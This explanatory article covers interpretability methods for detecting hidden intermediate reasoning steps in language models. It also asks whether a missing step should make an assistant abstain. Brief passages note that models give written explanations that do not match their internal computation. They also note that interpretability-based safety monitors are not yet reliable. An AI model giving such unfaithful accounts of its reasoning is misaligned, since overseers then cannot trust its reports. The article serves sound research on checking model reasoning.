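# Should an AI abstain when its internals show a missing intermediate step despite a confident answer?

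## The question and a worked example

Large language models often answer questions without writing down how they got there. Researchers can inspect some of the internal activity behind an answer, and in simple cases they can identify an intermediate step. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they may find activity that represents Texas. In other cases, the model answers confidently but researchers find no such step. An assistant that runs on the model could then answer anyway, work out the step in writing, add a warning, pass the question to a person, or *abstain*, which means declining to give a definite answer. The right choice depends on how often such answers are wrong and how much evidence a failure to find the step provides.

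### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

The Dallas question needs two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a *two-hop question* and call the unstated middle item, Texas, the *bridge*. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each fact as a function. If r₁ takes a city to its state and r₂ takes a state to its capital, the answer is r₂(r₁(Dallas)) = r₂(Texas) = Austin.

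A model that uses Texas as an intermediate step converts "Dallas" into an internal representation of Texas, then combines that with the request for a capital. Changing that representation changes the answer. A model could also give the same answer by linking Dallas directly to Austin, because the two names appear together in its training text or because the text contained this very question and its answer. This direct link is a *shortcut*, and in a model that relied on it alone, Texas would play no part in producing the answer.

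Telling them apart requires looking inside the model. A language model reads text as word-pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers for every word-piece, called the *hidden state*. The next layer revises this list, partly by using information from earlier in the text. The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers who report finding Texas in a hidden state have used some method to interpret a pattern in those numbers as the concept Texas.

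Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*. When the question is the main language of the country where Machu Picchu is, the model's path runs from Machu Picchu through Peru to Spanish. When they translated the hidden state for "Machu Picchu" into words, those words included "Peru". When the question is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, the model takes a shortcut directly to Paris. The words they list for "Eiffel Tower" include "Seine" and "Lyon" but not "France".

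In some models, the bridge appears in the middle layers and the answer in later ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model in which the bridge is strongly readable by layer 5 and the final answer gains probability only afterwards. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer often becomes readable as early as the bridge, or earlier. Searching for the bridge only at a fixed depth may therefore miss it.

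### Confidence and written reasoning

After the last layer, the model gives every word-piece in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of word-piece i, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. If "Austin" scores 3 points above the second-highest word-piece and all the others score far lower, "Austin" is about 20 times as probable as the second, roughly 95% to 5%.

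This *output probability* is one meaning of confidence, but it applies to a word, not a whole claim. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ran Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on unfinished sentences. After "Recent warming is discussed in terms of global", the model gave "warming" a probability of only 0.398. Other continuations, such as "temperatures", would have been equally true, so the low probability need not reflect doubt about the climate.

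*Stated confidence* is the confidence the model expresses in writing, such as "I am 95% sure". The model generates that sentence word by word like any other, and the stated confidence can differ from the output probability. A rule for abstaining has to specify which of the two it uses.

A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called *chain of thought*. Once it has written "Dallas is in Texas", it can read the word Texas when it produces the next word. Otherwise it has to make the connection silently, which can be hard. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks directly for a year. Even at 8 billion parameters and a trillion word-pieces of training text, no model in the study reliably beat guessing, which succeeds a third of the time.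 Larger models may well do better, and the test supplied its facts in the prompt, whereas the Dallas question draws on stored facts. Still, a model may not have made a silent connection, even one that looks trivial to a person.

### What Anthropic observed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence on the Dallas question comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

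The team had built a more readable stand-in for the model out of units called *features*, many of which correspond to concepts a person can name. They traced which features contributed to the answer. One group corresponded to Dallas, another to Texas, and others to capitals and to naming a capital. The main path ran from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin.

A path in a stand-in model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the team intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the features for naming a capital were largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced continuations that were not capitals. They also ran the same question about Oakland to find the California features, then returned to the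 Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which is evidence that the Texas features had helped determine the original answer.

The same trace also showed direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so on this question the model used both the two-step route and the shortcut in parallel. A rule that treats "used the bridge" and "used a shortcut" as exclusive would not fit this case. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they investigated.

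They also report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. The Dallas result does not seem to be specific to one model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that earlier work found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Patel and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B 100 questions of the same form, half about US states and half about countries, and their automated procedure found the bridge in 97 of them.

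When people checked the three failures by hand, they found that two did contain features for the bridge, which the procedure had overlooked. The third had none, at least in the trimmed-down trace that the researchers examined. The researchers also repeated the exercise with the model's raw neurons instead of the more readable features. For the question about Burlington, they found a group for Vermont among the features but not among the neurons, even though the model and prompt were the same. A *missing step* is therefore a step that a particular method fails to find, and the model may still have computed it.

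### Four cases

The answer to the Dallas question can be right or wrong, and a reading method can find the intermediate step or miss it, which gives four cases. Houston stands in for any wrong answer.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Step found** | Texas is readable and the model answers Austin. | Texas is readable and the model answers Houston. It had the bridge and went wrong afterwards, or another path outweighed it. |
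| **Step missing** | No Texas is readable and the model answers Austin. A shortcut worked, or the method overlooked the bridge. | No Texas is readable and the model answers Houston. A shortcut misled it, it guessed, or it went wrong in a way the method cannot show. |

A model can have a readable bridge and still give a wrong answer. Gemma-2-2B got some of the 100 capital questions wrong, and Patel and colleagues found usable bridges on those prompts too. Doubling the bridge's strength raised the probability of the correct answer and removing the bridge lowered it, whether or not the model had originally been right.

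When it answers, an assistant with access to its internal signals could at best learn which row it is in, but it also needs to know the column. Some combinations are still fairly easy. If the model is unsure and the step is missing, both signs favour caution, and if it is confident and the step is present, both favour answering. If it is confident but the step is missing, the signs conflict, and this bottom row contains good and bad answers that can look exactly alike.

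A model asked for the capital of the country containing the Eiffel Tower could go straight from the tower to Paris without using France, and it would be right. The same sort of association would take it from the Sydney Opera House to Sydney, which is wrong because the capital of Australia is Canberra. The model could be confident in both cases, and a search of its internals could fail to find the country in either. An assistant that always abstained when the country was missing would refuse to name Paris, while one that always trusted its confidence would sometimes name Sydney.

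### Three things that can be missing

People use "missing step" for several different problems, which have different remedies. Here it means that researchers cannot find a step in the model's computation, for example when they find no representation of Texas in the hidden states.

A step can also be missing from the written reasoning. If Claude 3.5 Haiku answers only "Austin", its text doesn't mention Texas, even though the model represented Texas internally. In a similar medical example from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had driven that answer, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the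 model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite.

A model can also describe steps that it did not use. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic another way. A written derivation therefore does not establish that the model used those steps to reach its original answer. Asking for one may still be worthwhile, because it gives the model a chance to work through the problem again.

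The third gap is ambiguity in the user's question. "What is the capital of the state containing Portland?" has two correct answers, Salem for the Portland in Oregon and Augusta for the one in Maine. A model's hidden states might clearly show Oregon as the intermediate step, yet its answer would still be wrong for someone who meant Maine. Better inspection of the hidden states would not fix this, so the assistant should ask which Portland the user means.

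### Two intuitions

Many people's first reaction to a confident answer with a missing step is that the assistant should withhold it. Asserting something invites others to rely on it, and listeners usually assume that the speaker has grounds for it. If a doctor named a drug but could not connect it to the patient's condition, a good record with other patients would be only partly reassuring. The missing step is also an engineering worry because, as Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2024, if a model recalls a combined fact whole, correcting the simple facts underneath it will not correct the combination. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and engineers updated that one fact in the model. The route through Texas would now lead to Houston, but a shortcut from Dallas would still produce Austin, quite possibly with as much confidence as before.

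The opposite view is that a reliable memory needs no derivation. Most people who know that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France did not reason their way there, and nobody expects them to abstain. Even the two-step route to Austin relies on recall, since the model remembers both that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. If recall is good enough for each step, it is hard to see why recalling the whole answer should be ruled out in principle. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is a similar case. Its method relies partly on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and 95 is the right answer whether or not the model carried a 1. On this view, the assistant should judge by its record. If the answers it gives at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, it may give them and say how sure it is.

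For Dallas the second view seems right, because the answer is stable and easy to check, and abstaining would help nobody. The case for requiring grounds is stronger when the underlying facts may have changed, or when a strong association points to the wrong answer, as it does with Sydney. Much of the remaining disagreement is over how often answers without a readable bridge are wrong compared with equally confident answers that have one, which researchers can measure. If the answers without a bridge are wrong no more often, the missing step gives little reason to abstain. If they are wrong three times as often, the model's memory is less reliable than its confidence suggests, and an assistant should treat the missing step as a warning.

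## How researchers look for an intermediate step inside a model

To compare answers that have a readable bridge with answers that lack one, researchers must first sort them. The feature tracing Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku is laborious, so many studies use simpler methods. These take a single hidden state, often the one at "Dallas" or at the last word of the question, and turn it into words or a score. All of these simpler methods can miss a bridge that the model computed, and some can also indicate one that it didn't compute.

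### Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary

The simplest method, the *logit lens*, reuses a part that every language model already has. To choose its next word, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a large grid of numbers, W_U, which has one column for each word-piece in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same grid to a hidden state h from an earlier layer and computes softmax(h·W_U), where softmax converts scores into probabilities. In Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 word-pieces. To score "Texas", the logit lens multiplies each number in h by the matching number in the "Texas" column and adds the results. The researcher then ranks all 32,000 word-pieces and checks how high "Texas" comes.

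Yiran Yang and colleagues' reading of "Machu Picchu" gave high scores to "tree", "pool" and "Jesus" as well as "Peru", so someone who did not already expect Peru might not have picked it out. The cut-off for the ranking also matters. The team looked at the top 1,000 word-pieces, and the final answer's average rank settled at about 980, so a list half as long could easily have left it out.

The *entity recall score* narrows the search to one name. Sohee Yang and colleagues defined it in their 2024 study for prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They take the hidden state x at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculate

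log softmax(LayerNorm(x)·W_U)

for the first word-piece of the bridge's name, here "Stevie". LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model itself applies before producing its output. The score is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and a probability of 1% gives about −4.6.

A single score means little, so the researchers compared pairs of prompts. They replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", which Stevie Wonder did not sing, and checked whether the score for "Stevie" was higher with the original prompt. By chance, this would happen half the time. In LLaMA 2 7B, it happened 71% of the time at the best layer. When they instead changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the best layer reached 63%. Larger models recalled the bridge more often. The 45,595 prompts tested are enough to establish that recall happens, but a method that beats chance by 21 points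 is a weak guide to any one answer.

The score uses only the first word-piece of a name, so if a model splits "New York", "New Jersey" and "New Mexico" after "New", all three states get the same score. The researchers also expected a real bridge to be spread over several layers and word-pieces, and suggested that their results may understate how much two-step reasoning the models do.

A deeper weakness of the logit lens is its assumption that an early layer encodes "Texas" in the same way as the last one, which need not be true. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a correction, the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the hidden state alters the final hidden states at that position and later ones, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a grid J. The reading becomes softmax(W_U·norm(J·h)),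 where norm is again the model's rescaling step. If J leaves h unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The same paper compares both with the *tuned lens*, which researchers train to match the model's eventual output. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. On the Dallas question, it might show Austin at a layer where the model is still representing Texas, so a researcher could mistake a two-step answer for a shortcut.

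Even the Jacobian lens gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in one word-piece. Its advantage may not extend to every model. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compares it with the logit lens on two small, old models. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in one and at 22 of 23 in the other. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then reported an improved version, the J++ lens. They found that some word positions contribute very noisy measurements to the average, so they grouped similar hidden states, fitted a separate grid to each group and largely discarded the groups that gave poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens detected intermediate steps more reliably than the original, so some steps that had counted as missing were present in the model.

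### Using a language model as the reader

A list of word-pieces can express only part of what a hidden state contains, so *Patchscopes*, introduced by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in 2024, has a language model describe the hidden state in a sentence. The researcher copies the hidden state for, say, "the state containing Dallas" and inserts it into a second prompt in place of a dummy word, x. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, the second prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with x. The model continues the pattern by describing what the inserted hidden state represents. If it writes that Texas is a state in the southern US, the researcher counts Texas as readable.

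Patchscopes can handle names of any length and needs no training. But the model generates text even when the hidden state contains too little to describe, which is common in early layers, and this invented text can mention the right entity by accident. *Layer-Order Inversion* ran the procedure three times per question, filtered out suspect outputs by comparing sentences for similarity, and reported results with and without the filter.

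*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training models to describe hidden states. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and adjusts the second to reconstruct better. The goal is to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the hidden state h and its reconstruction ĥ.

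The team first trained both copies on text summaries, because without that step the descriptions were nonsense. They scored the reconstructions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average hidden state. The early versions scored 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished ones 0.6 to 0.8. Unlike the entity recall score, the method does not require anyone to name the bridge in advance, which would matter for an assistant that has to handle questions nobody has prepared for.

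Training does not directly penalise false statements, and the descriptions contain many. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text did not include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring word-pieces. The lower accuracy on details is a problem for finding a bridge, which is usually a detail. For example, a description may well be right that a US state is involved but name the wrong one.

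### The Attribute Rate Ratio

A different approach is to ask whether the hidden state contains more about the bridge or more about the answer. Yiran Yang and colleagues start from the top 1,000 word-pieces that the logit lens gives for the subject of the question, such as "Machu Picchu". They then collect Wikipedia paragraphs about the bridge, Peru, remove common words and fragments, and calculate what share of the 1,000 word-pieces appears in what is left. This share is the *attribute rate*, AR. A word such as "Andes" could count towards Peru even if "Peru" itself were absent. They do the same for the answer, Spanish, and combine the two:

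ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer))

An answer is classified as having used the bridge if its *Attribute Rate Ratio* is above zero, and as a shortcut otherwise. The calculation uses several consecutive layers, five for LLaMA 2 7B, around the point where the attribute rate levels off.

For that model, the attribute rate on questions that the researchers had labelled as two-step averaged 58% for the bridge and 38% for the answer, and log(58/38) is about 0.42. On questions labelled as shortcuts, the rates averaged 5% and 35%, which gives about −1.95. The answer's rate hardly differs between the two groups, so nearly all of the difference in the ratio comes from the bridge's rate. The measure would probably distinguish the groups less clearly when bridge and answer share much of their vocabulary, as France and Paris do.

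To label the questions, the team first tested for shortcuts by hiding part of each prompt. A model that still answers "Paris" when the prompt no longer mentions the Eiffel Tower cannot be working from the tower to France. A question counted as two-step if it had a single answer and these tests showed no shortcut. The model also had to name the bridge when it reasoned in writing. Of 4,728 two-hop questions for LLaMA 2 7B, 1,878 qualified as shortcuts and 328 as two-step. The other 2,522, more than half, fit neither label.

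On the labelled questions, the ratio correctly classified 90.3% of the shortcuts and 87.8% of the two-step cases. The figures were similar for seven other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. But shortcuts were almost six times as common as two-step cases, so labelling every answer a shortcut would have been right 85% of the time. The published rates imply that about 470 answers had a positive ratio, of which only 288 (61%) were two-step cases. Of the roughly 1,736 answers with a ratio of zero or below, 98% were shortcuts. A "no bridge" result was therefore much more reliable than a "bridge used" result on this set. With equal numbers of each kind, both results would be right about nine times in ten.

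The labels are open to question because they depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge may not match its internal process. The team also designed the ratio after studying the same two sets. Both sets contain only clear-cut cases, so the ratio's 90% accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it would classify a mixed case, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku reaching Austin through Texas and directly from Dallas at once.

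The researchers also tested how the attribute rates responded to changes in the question and in the model. First, they replaced the subject so that the question pointed to a different bridge. In the two-step cases, the rate for the original bridge fell from 58% to 15%. This shows that the measure follows the subject of the question, but it is only modestly reassuring, since a question that no longer mentions Machu Picchu would call up fewer words about Peru whether or not the model had been using them. In the second, more informative check, they trained the model further on text that paired subjects directly with answers, to encourage shortcuts. The bridge's rate in the two-step cases fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate fell only from 38% to 37%. On average the ratio moved below zero, as it should if the training had replaced two-step answers with shortcuts.

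### What happened when documents contradicted the model

If the ratio captures something real about how a model reaches an answer, it should also help predict how the model reacts to new information. Yiran Yang and colleagues tested this with two-hop questions and short documents. When LLaMA 2 answered correctly unaided, they gave it a false document. For example, they told it that William W. Blair was born in Beijing and asked for the county of Blair's birthplace. When it answered wrongly unaided, they gave it a true one, such as a statement that Nicole Kidman produced the film *Rabbit Hole*, before asking about the producer's spouse. The results for the 7B model were:

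| Answer without a document | Document | Answer with the document | Share with a positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | False | Still right | 23% |
| Right | False | Wrong | 46% |
| Wrong | True | Right | 74% |
| Wrong | True | Still wrong | 48% |

Based on the ratio, most answers that survived a false document were classed as shortcuts, and most that a true document corrected were classed as two-step. This fits the idea that a document can replace the bridge when a model uses one, but has no effect on a direct association. The gap on the false documents was wider for the larger 13B model, at 21% against 58%. The percentages published for that model's corrected answers add up to 110%, so they cannot be used.

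The connection is loose. Even among the answers that a false document overturned, 54% had a ratio at or below zero in the 7B model. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as how familiar the model was with the people involved. Still, the result suggests that when a step is missing, looking up the first fact and adding it to the prompt may not be enough, because a model with a strong shortcut may ignore it.

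### Readable steps and used steps

An intermediate step may be readable inside a model yet have no influence on its answer. In *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages of Spanish text and asked it either to continue the passage or to name a famous author who wrote in that language. The word "Spanish" was equally readable inside the model in both tasks. When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so only the author task depended on the pattern.

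To find out whether a model uses a step, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes. Yiran Yang and colleagues did this by removing information about the bridge. They projected the subject's hidden state onto the vocabulary, lowered the scores of words related to the bridge, and converted the altered scores back into a hidden state with an approximate inverse of W_U. They didn't change the scores of words related to the answer, and they slightly raised the scores of words related to the subject, so that the rest of the content stayed roughly the same. When the model continued from the altered state, the probability of the correct answer dropped, more sharply in the 7B model than in the 13B one. This is evidence that the bridge information had been helping.

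A large enough disturbance of any kind can damage an answer, so a convincing test also makes an unrelated change of the same size for comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a different setting and found that their targeted edit changed the model's behaviour more than a random one. The test can also miss a two-step route if the model has a shortcut as well, because the model may still reach the answer through the shortcut after the bridge is removed.

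Replacing an intermediate step is often more revealing than removing it, because it predicts a specific wrong answer. *Verbalizable Representations* tested this with a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" was readable in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the pattern for "ant" might already contain some of "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model settled on the animal first and then worked out the number of legs.

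The 30% to 46% of exchanges that failed are harder to interpret. In some, the model may not have used the bridge, and in others the lens may have captured it poorly. Sohee Yang and colleagues found similar limits with a gentler intervention. They altered the hidden state to raise the entity recall score for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the answer about the singer's mother moved closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder outright. It did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recall of the bridge and this second effect occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases.

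### Why a reading can come up empty

When a method finds no Texas behind the answer Austin, there are at least five possible explanations:

- The model did not compute the bridge. It may not know which state Dallas is in, or may have failed to recall it in this context, and it guessed a plausible capital.
- The model computed the bridge at another word or layer. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum and a rigged calculator that returned 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491. Its internals suggested that it had worked out the sum while reading the question and returned to that result later, so a search limited to the calculator's output would have missed the calculation.
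- The model computed the bridge late. If Texas becomes available only in the last few layers, a search of the middle layers finds nothing, and the model has few layers left in which to look up the capital. *Layer-Order Inversion* cites earlier experiments in which copying a later hidden state back into an earlier layer improved answers to multi-hop questions.
- The model stored the bridge in a form that the method cannot read. It may be spread over several word-pieces, or it may not match any single word.
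- The model bypassed the bridge and went straight from Dallas to Austin.

*Verbalizable Representations* describes a case in which a model stored information that the Jacobian lens did not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with short lines, it broke its own lines at about the right width, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the passage. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers became readable at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Exchanging the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but the same exchange had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

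Researchers can therefore also run a simple check for a missing bridge by asking the model directly which state Dallas is in and seeing whether Texas becomes readable. If it does, the model can represent Texas in a form that the method can read, so ignorance is a less likely explanation. Researchers still can't tell from this check what happened during the original answer, because the new question may have caused the model to represent Texas.

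An empty reading alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct, and they call for different responses. Guessing is a reason to distrust the answer, computing the bridge elsewhere is not, and taking a shortcut may or may not be, as with Paris and Sydney. Searching more layers and more words makes researchers less likely to overlook a bridge, but with a noisy method it also makes them more likely to find one by accident.

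### Steps out of order

If models always found the bridge in earlier layers than the answer, a researcher could treat an early appearance of Austin as a sign of a shortcut. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested whether this order holds on questions with up to four hops, using only questions where the model got both the whole chain and each separate fact right.

On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes first detected the bridge at the subject of the question around layer 5 on average, before the answer appeared at the last word around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the last word around layer 4, before even the first bridge appeared at the subject, around layer 6. Patchscopes is noisiest in these early layers, but the order stayed the same after the researchers filtered out suspect readings. In GPT-J-6B, an older model, the final answer to four-hop questions appeared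 well after the first bridge appeared at the subject, but before any bridge became readable at the last word.

The researchers' explanation is that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, some of them several hops away, and later layers select the ones relevant to the question. To test whether the early traces of the answer mattered, they replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few words did more harm than disturbing the subject. The same disturbance did much less harm in Llama 3, a stronger model. Early traces of the answer therefore seem to influence weaker models more.

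Some computations run in order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The Jacobian lens showed 21 reaching the top of its ranking about 70% of the way through the model, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers. Arithmetic may require this order, because the model needs 21 before it can double it, whereas it can recall a familiar fact about Texas before it has settled on Texas. So, especially for recalled facts, an answer that becomes readable before the intermediate step is weak evidence of a shortcut.

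### How far researchers trust these tools

Researchers now use such readings in practical safety work, mostly as a source of leads. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that do this. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar move at Google DeepMind away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

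Demand for the tools is still growing because written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, they will give more correct answers without visible steps, and internal readings may be the only way to check them.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, calls the Jacobian lens useful but limited and suggests using it to generate hypotheses about odd behaviour during audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend reading their text descriptions for recurring themes, then confirming anything important with slower methods. This works for an auditor, who can spend hours swapping one concept for another to learn whether a model used it, but an assistant answering a user has seconds and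 would usually have to act on the first reading.

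## How often answers without the step are wrong

An assistant that acts on a first reading needs to know how much that reading changes the chance of error. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, searched for the bridge both on questions that a model got right and on questions that it got wrong, so their results allow a rough estimate. The newest model they used was LLaMA 3, from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but the calculation is the same for any model.

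### The Hopping Too Late experiment

The team built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they tried to remove the questions that the model could answer by a shortcut. In this example, they prompted the model with "The spouse of the performer is", which omits the song title, and "The spouse of Imagine is", which omits the performer relation. If the model answered Yoko Ono to either prompt, they dropped the question. More than 70,000 questions per model remained.

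They drew two groups from these. In the first, the model answered the two-hop question correctly and could also name the bridge, such as the performer of "Imagine". In the second, it knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. After sampling evenly across types of bridge, they had 388 right answers and 351 wrong ones for LLaMA 2 7B.

They looked for the bridge with Patchscopes, which has a model describe a hidden state in words. They took the hidden state at the end of "Imagine" from every layer, inserted it at every layer of the second prompt and generated three descriptions each time. They counted the bridge as found if any description named it. In a model with 32 layers, this takes about 3,000 descriptions per question, far more than an assistant could practically generate for each answer.

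The first two columns of figures below show what Biran and colleagues measured. The last two apply their rates to 1,000 confident answers, assuming that 100 are wrong and that the assistant abstains whenever it cannot find the bridge.

| Model | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | Answers withheld | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 455 | 7.5% |
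| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 511 | 9.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 540 | 10.0% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 376 | 9.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 247 | 10.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 282 | 8.5% |

Even with this exhaustive search, the bridge was missing from between 25% and 54% of the right answers.

### What the rule would do to 1,000 answers

For LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge is unreadable in 396 (44%) of the 900 right answers and 59 (59%) of the 100 wrong ones. The assistant would therefore withhold 455 answers, almost seven right ones for every wrong one. It would give the other 545, of which 41 are wrong, so the error rate among the answers it gives would fall from 10% to 7.5%.

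Among the withheld answers, 13% are wrong, so answers without a readable bridge are about 1.7 times as likely to be wrong as answers with one. With more than 350 questions in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But 87% of the withheld answers are right, so the lack of a readable bridge is a poor reason to abstain on its own.

For the 13B model, the same rule would withhold 459 right answers and 52 wrong ones. Of the 489 that remain, 48 would be wrong, an error rate of 9.8%. Withholding 511 answers at random would leave the rate at 10%, so the rule would barely help. For Pythia 6.9B, the rule would slightly raise the error rate, because the bridge was a little easier to find when the model was wrong.

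The 10% is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The strength of the signal does not depend on it. If r is the share of right answers with a readable bridge and w the share of wrong answers with one, then

odds of error when the bridge is missing = odds of error before looking × (1 − w)/(1 − r)

For LLaMA 2 7B the last factor is 0.59/0.44, or about 1.34. A missing bridge would therefore raise a confident answer's chance of error from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 13%, or from 2% to 2.7%.

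The rule is weak mostly because, in a large number of right answers, nobody can find the bridge. A method that found it in more of them would make the signal useful. If a method found the bridge in 95% of right answers and still in 41% of wrong ones, then by the same formula the assistant would withhold only 104 answers in 1,000, and 59 of those would be wrong.

These rates come from filtered questions. The wrong answers exclude every case in which the model did not know one of the two facts. If a model does not know which state Dallas is in, Texas will not appear as the bridge, so in ordinary use checking for a missing bridge might catch more errors than the table suggests. The filters also removed right answers that looked like shortcuts. Ordinary use includes these answers, often without a bridge, and the rule would withhold them too. Biran and colleagues did not select answers for confidence,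 so applying their rates to confident answers assumes that the bridge is as readable in those as in the rest, which may not be true.

### Wrong answers that were nearly right

In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge became readable around layer 9 on average when the model was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes found Lennon too late, after the layers that could have supplied his spouse. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

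They tested the idea with a procedure they call *back-patching*. They ran a question, copied a hidden state from a later layer, then ran the question again with the copy inserted at the same word in an earlier layer. This let the model reuse layers it had already passed. In 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word, at least one such copy led to the correct answer.

That range is an upper limit, because a question counted if just one pair of a later and an earlier layer succeeded, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs. Some successes may therefore be luck. An assistant would also not know which of the resulting answers to believe, since the researchers identified successes by comparing them with the known answer. They say that the procedure is not a practical way to answer questions and that written reasoning would work far better.

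Still, the models had learned both facts, and in a third to two thirds of the failures, Patchscopes could find the correct final answer at the last word of the question. An assistant that abstains in such a case gives up on a question it could probably answer correctly on another attempt.

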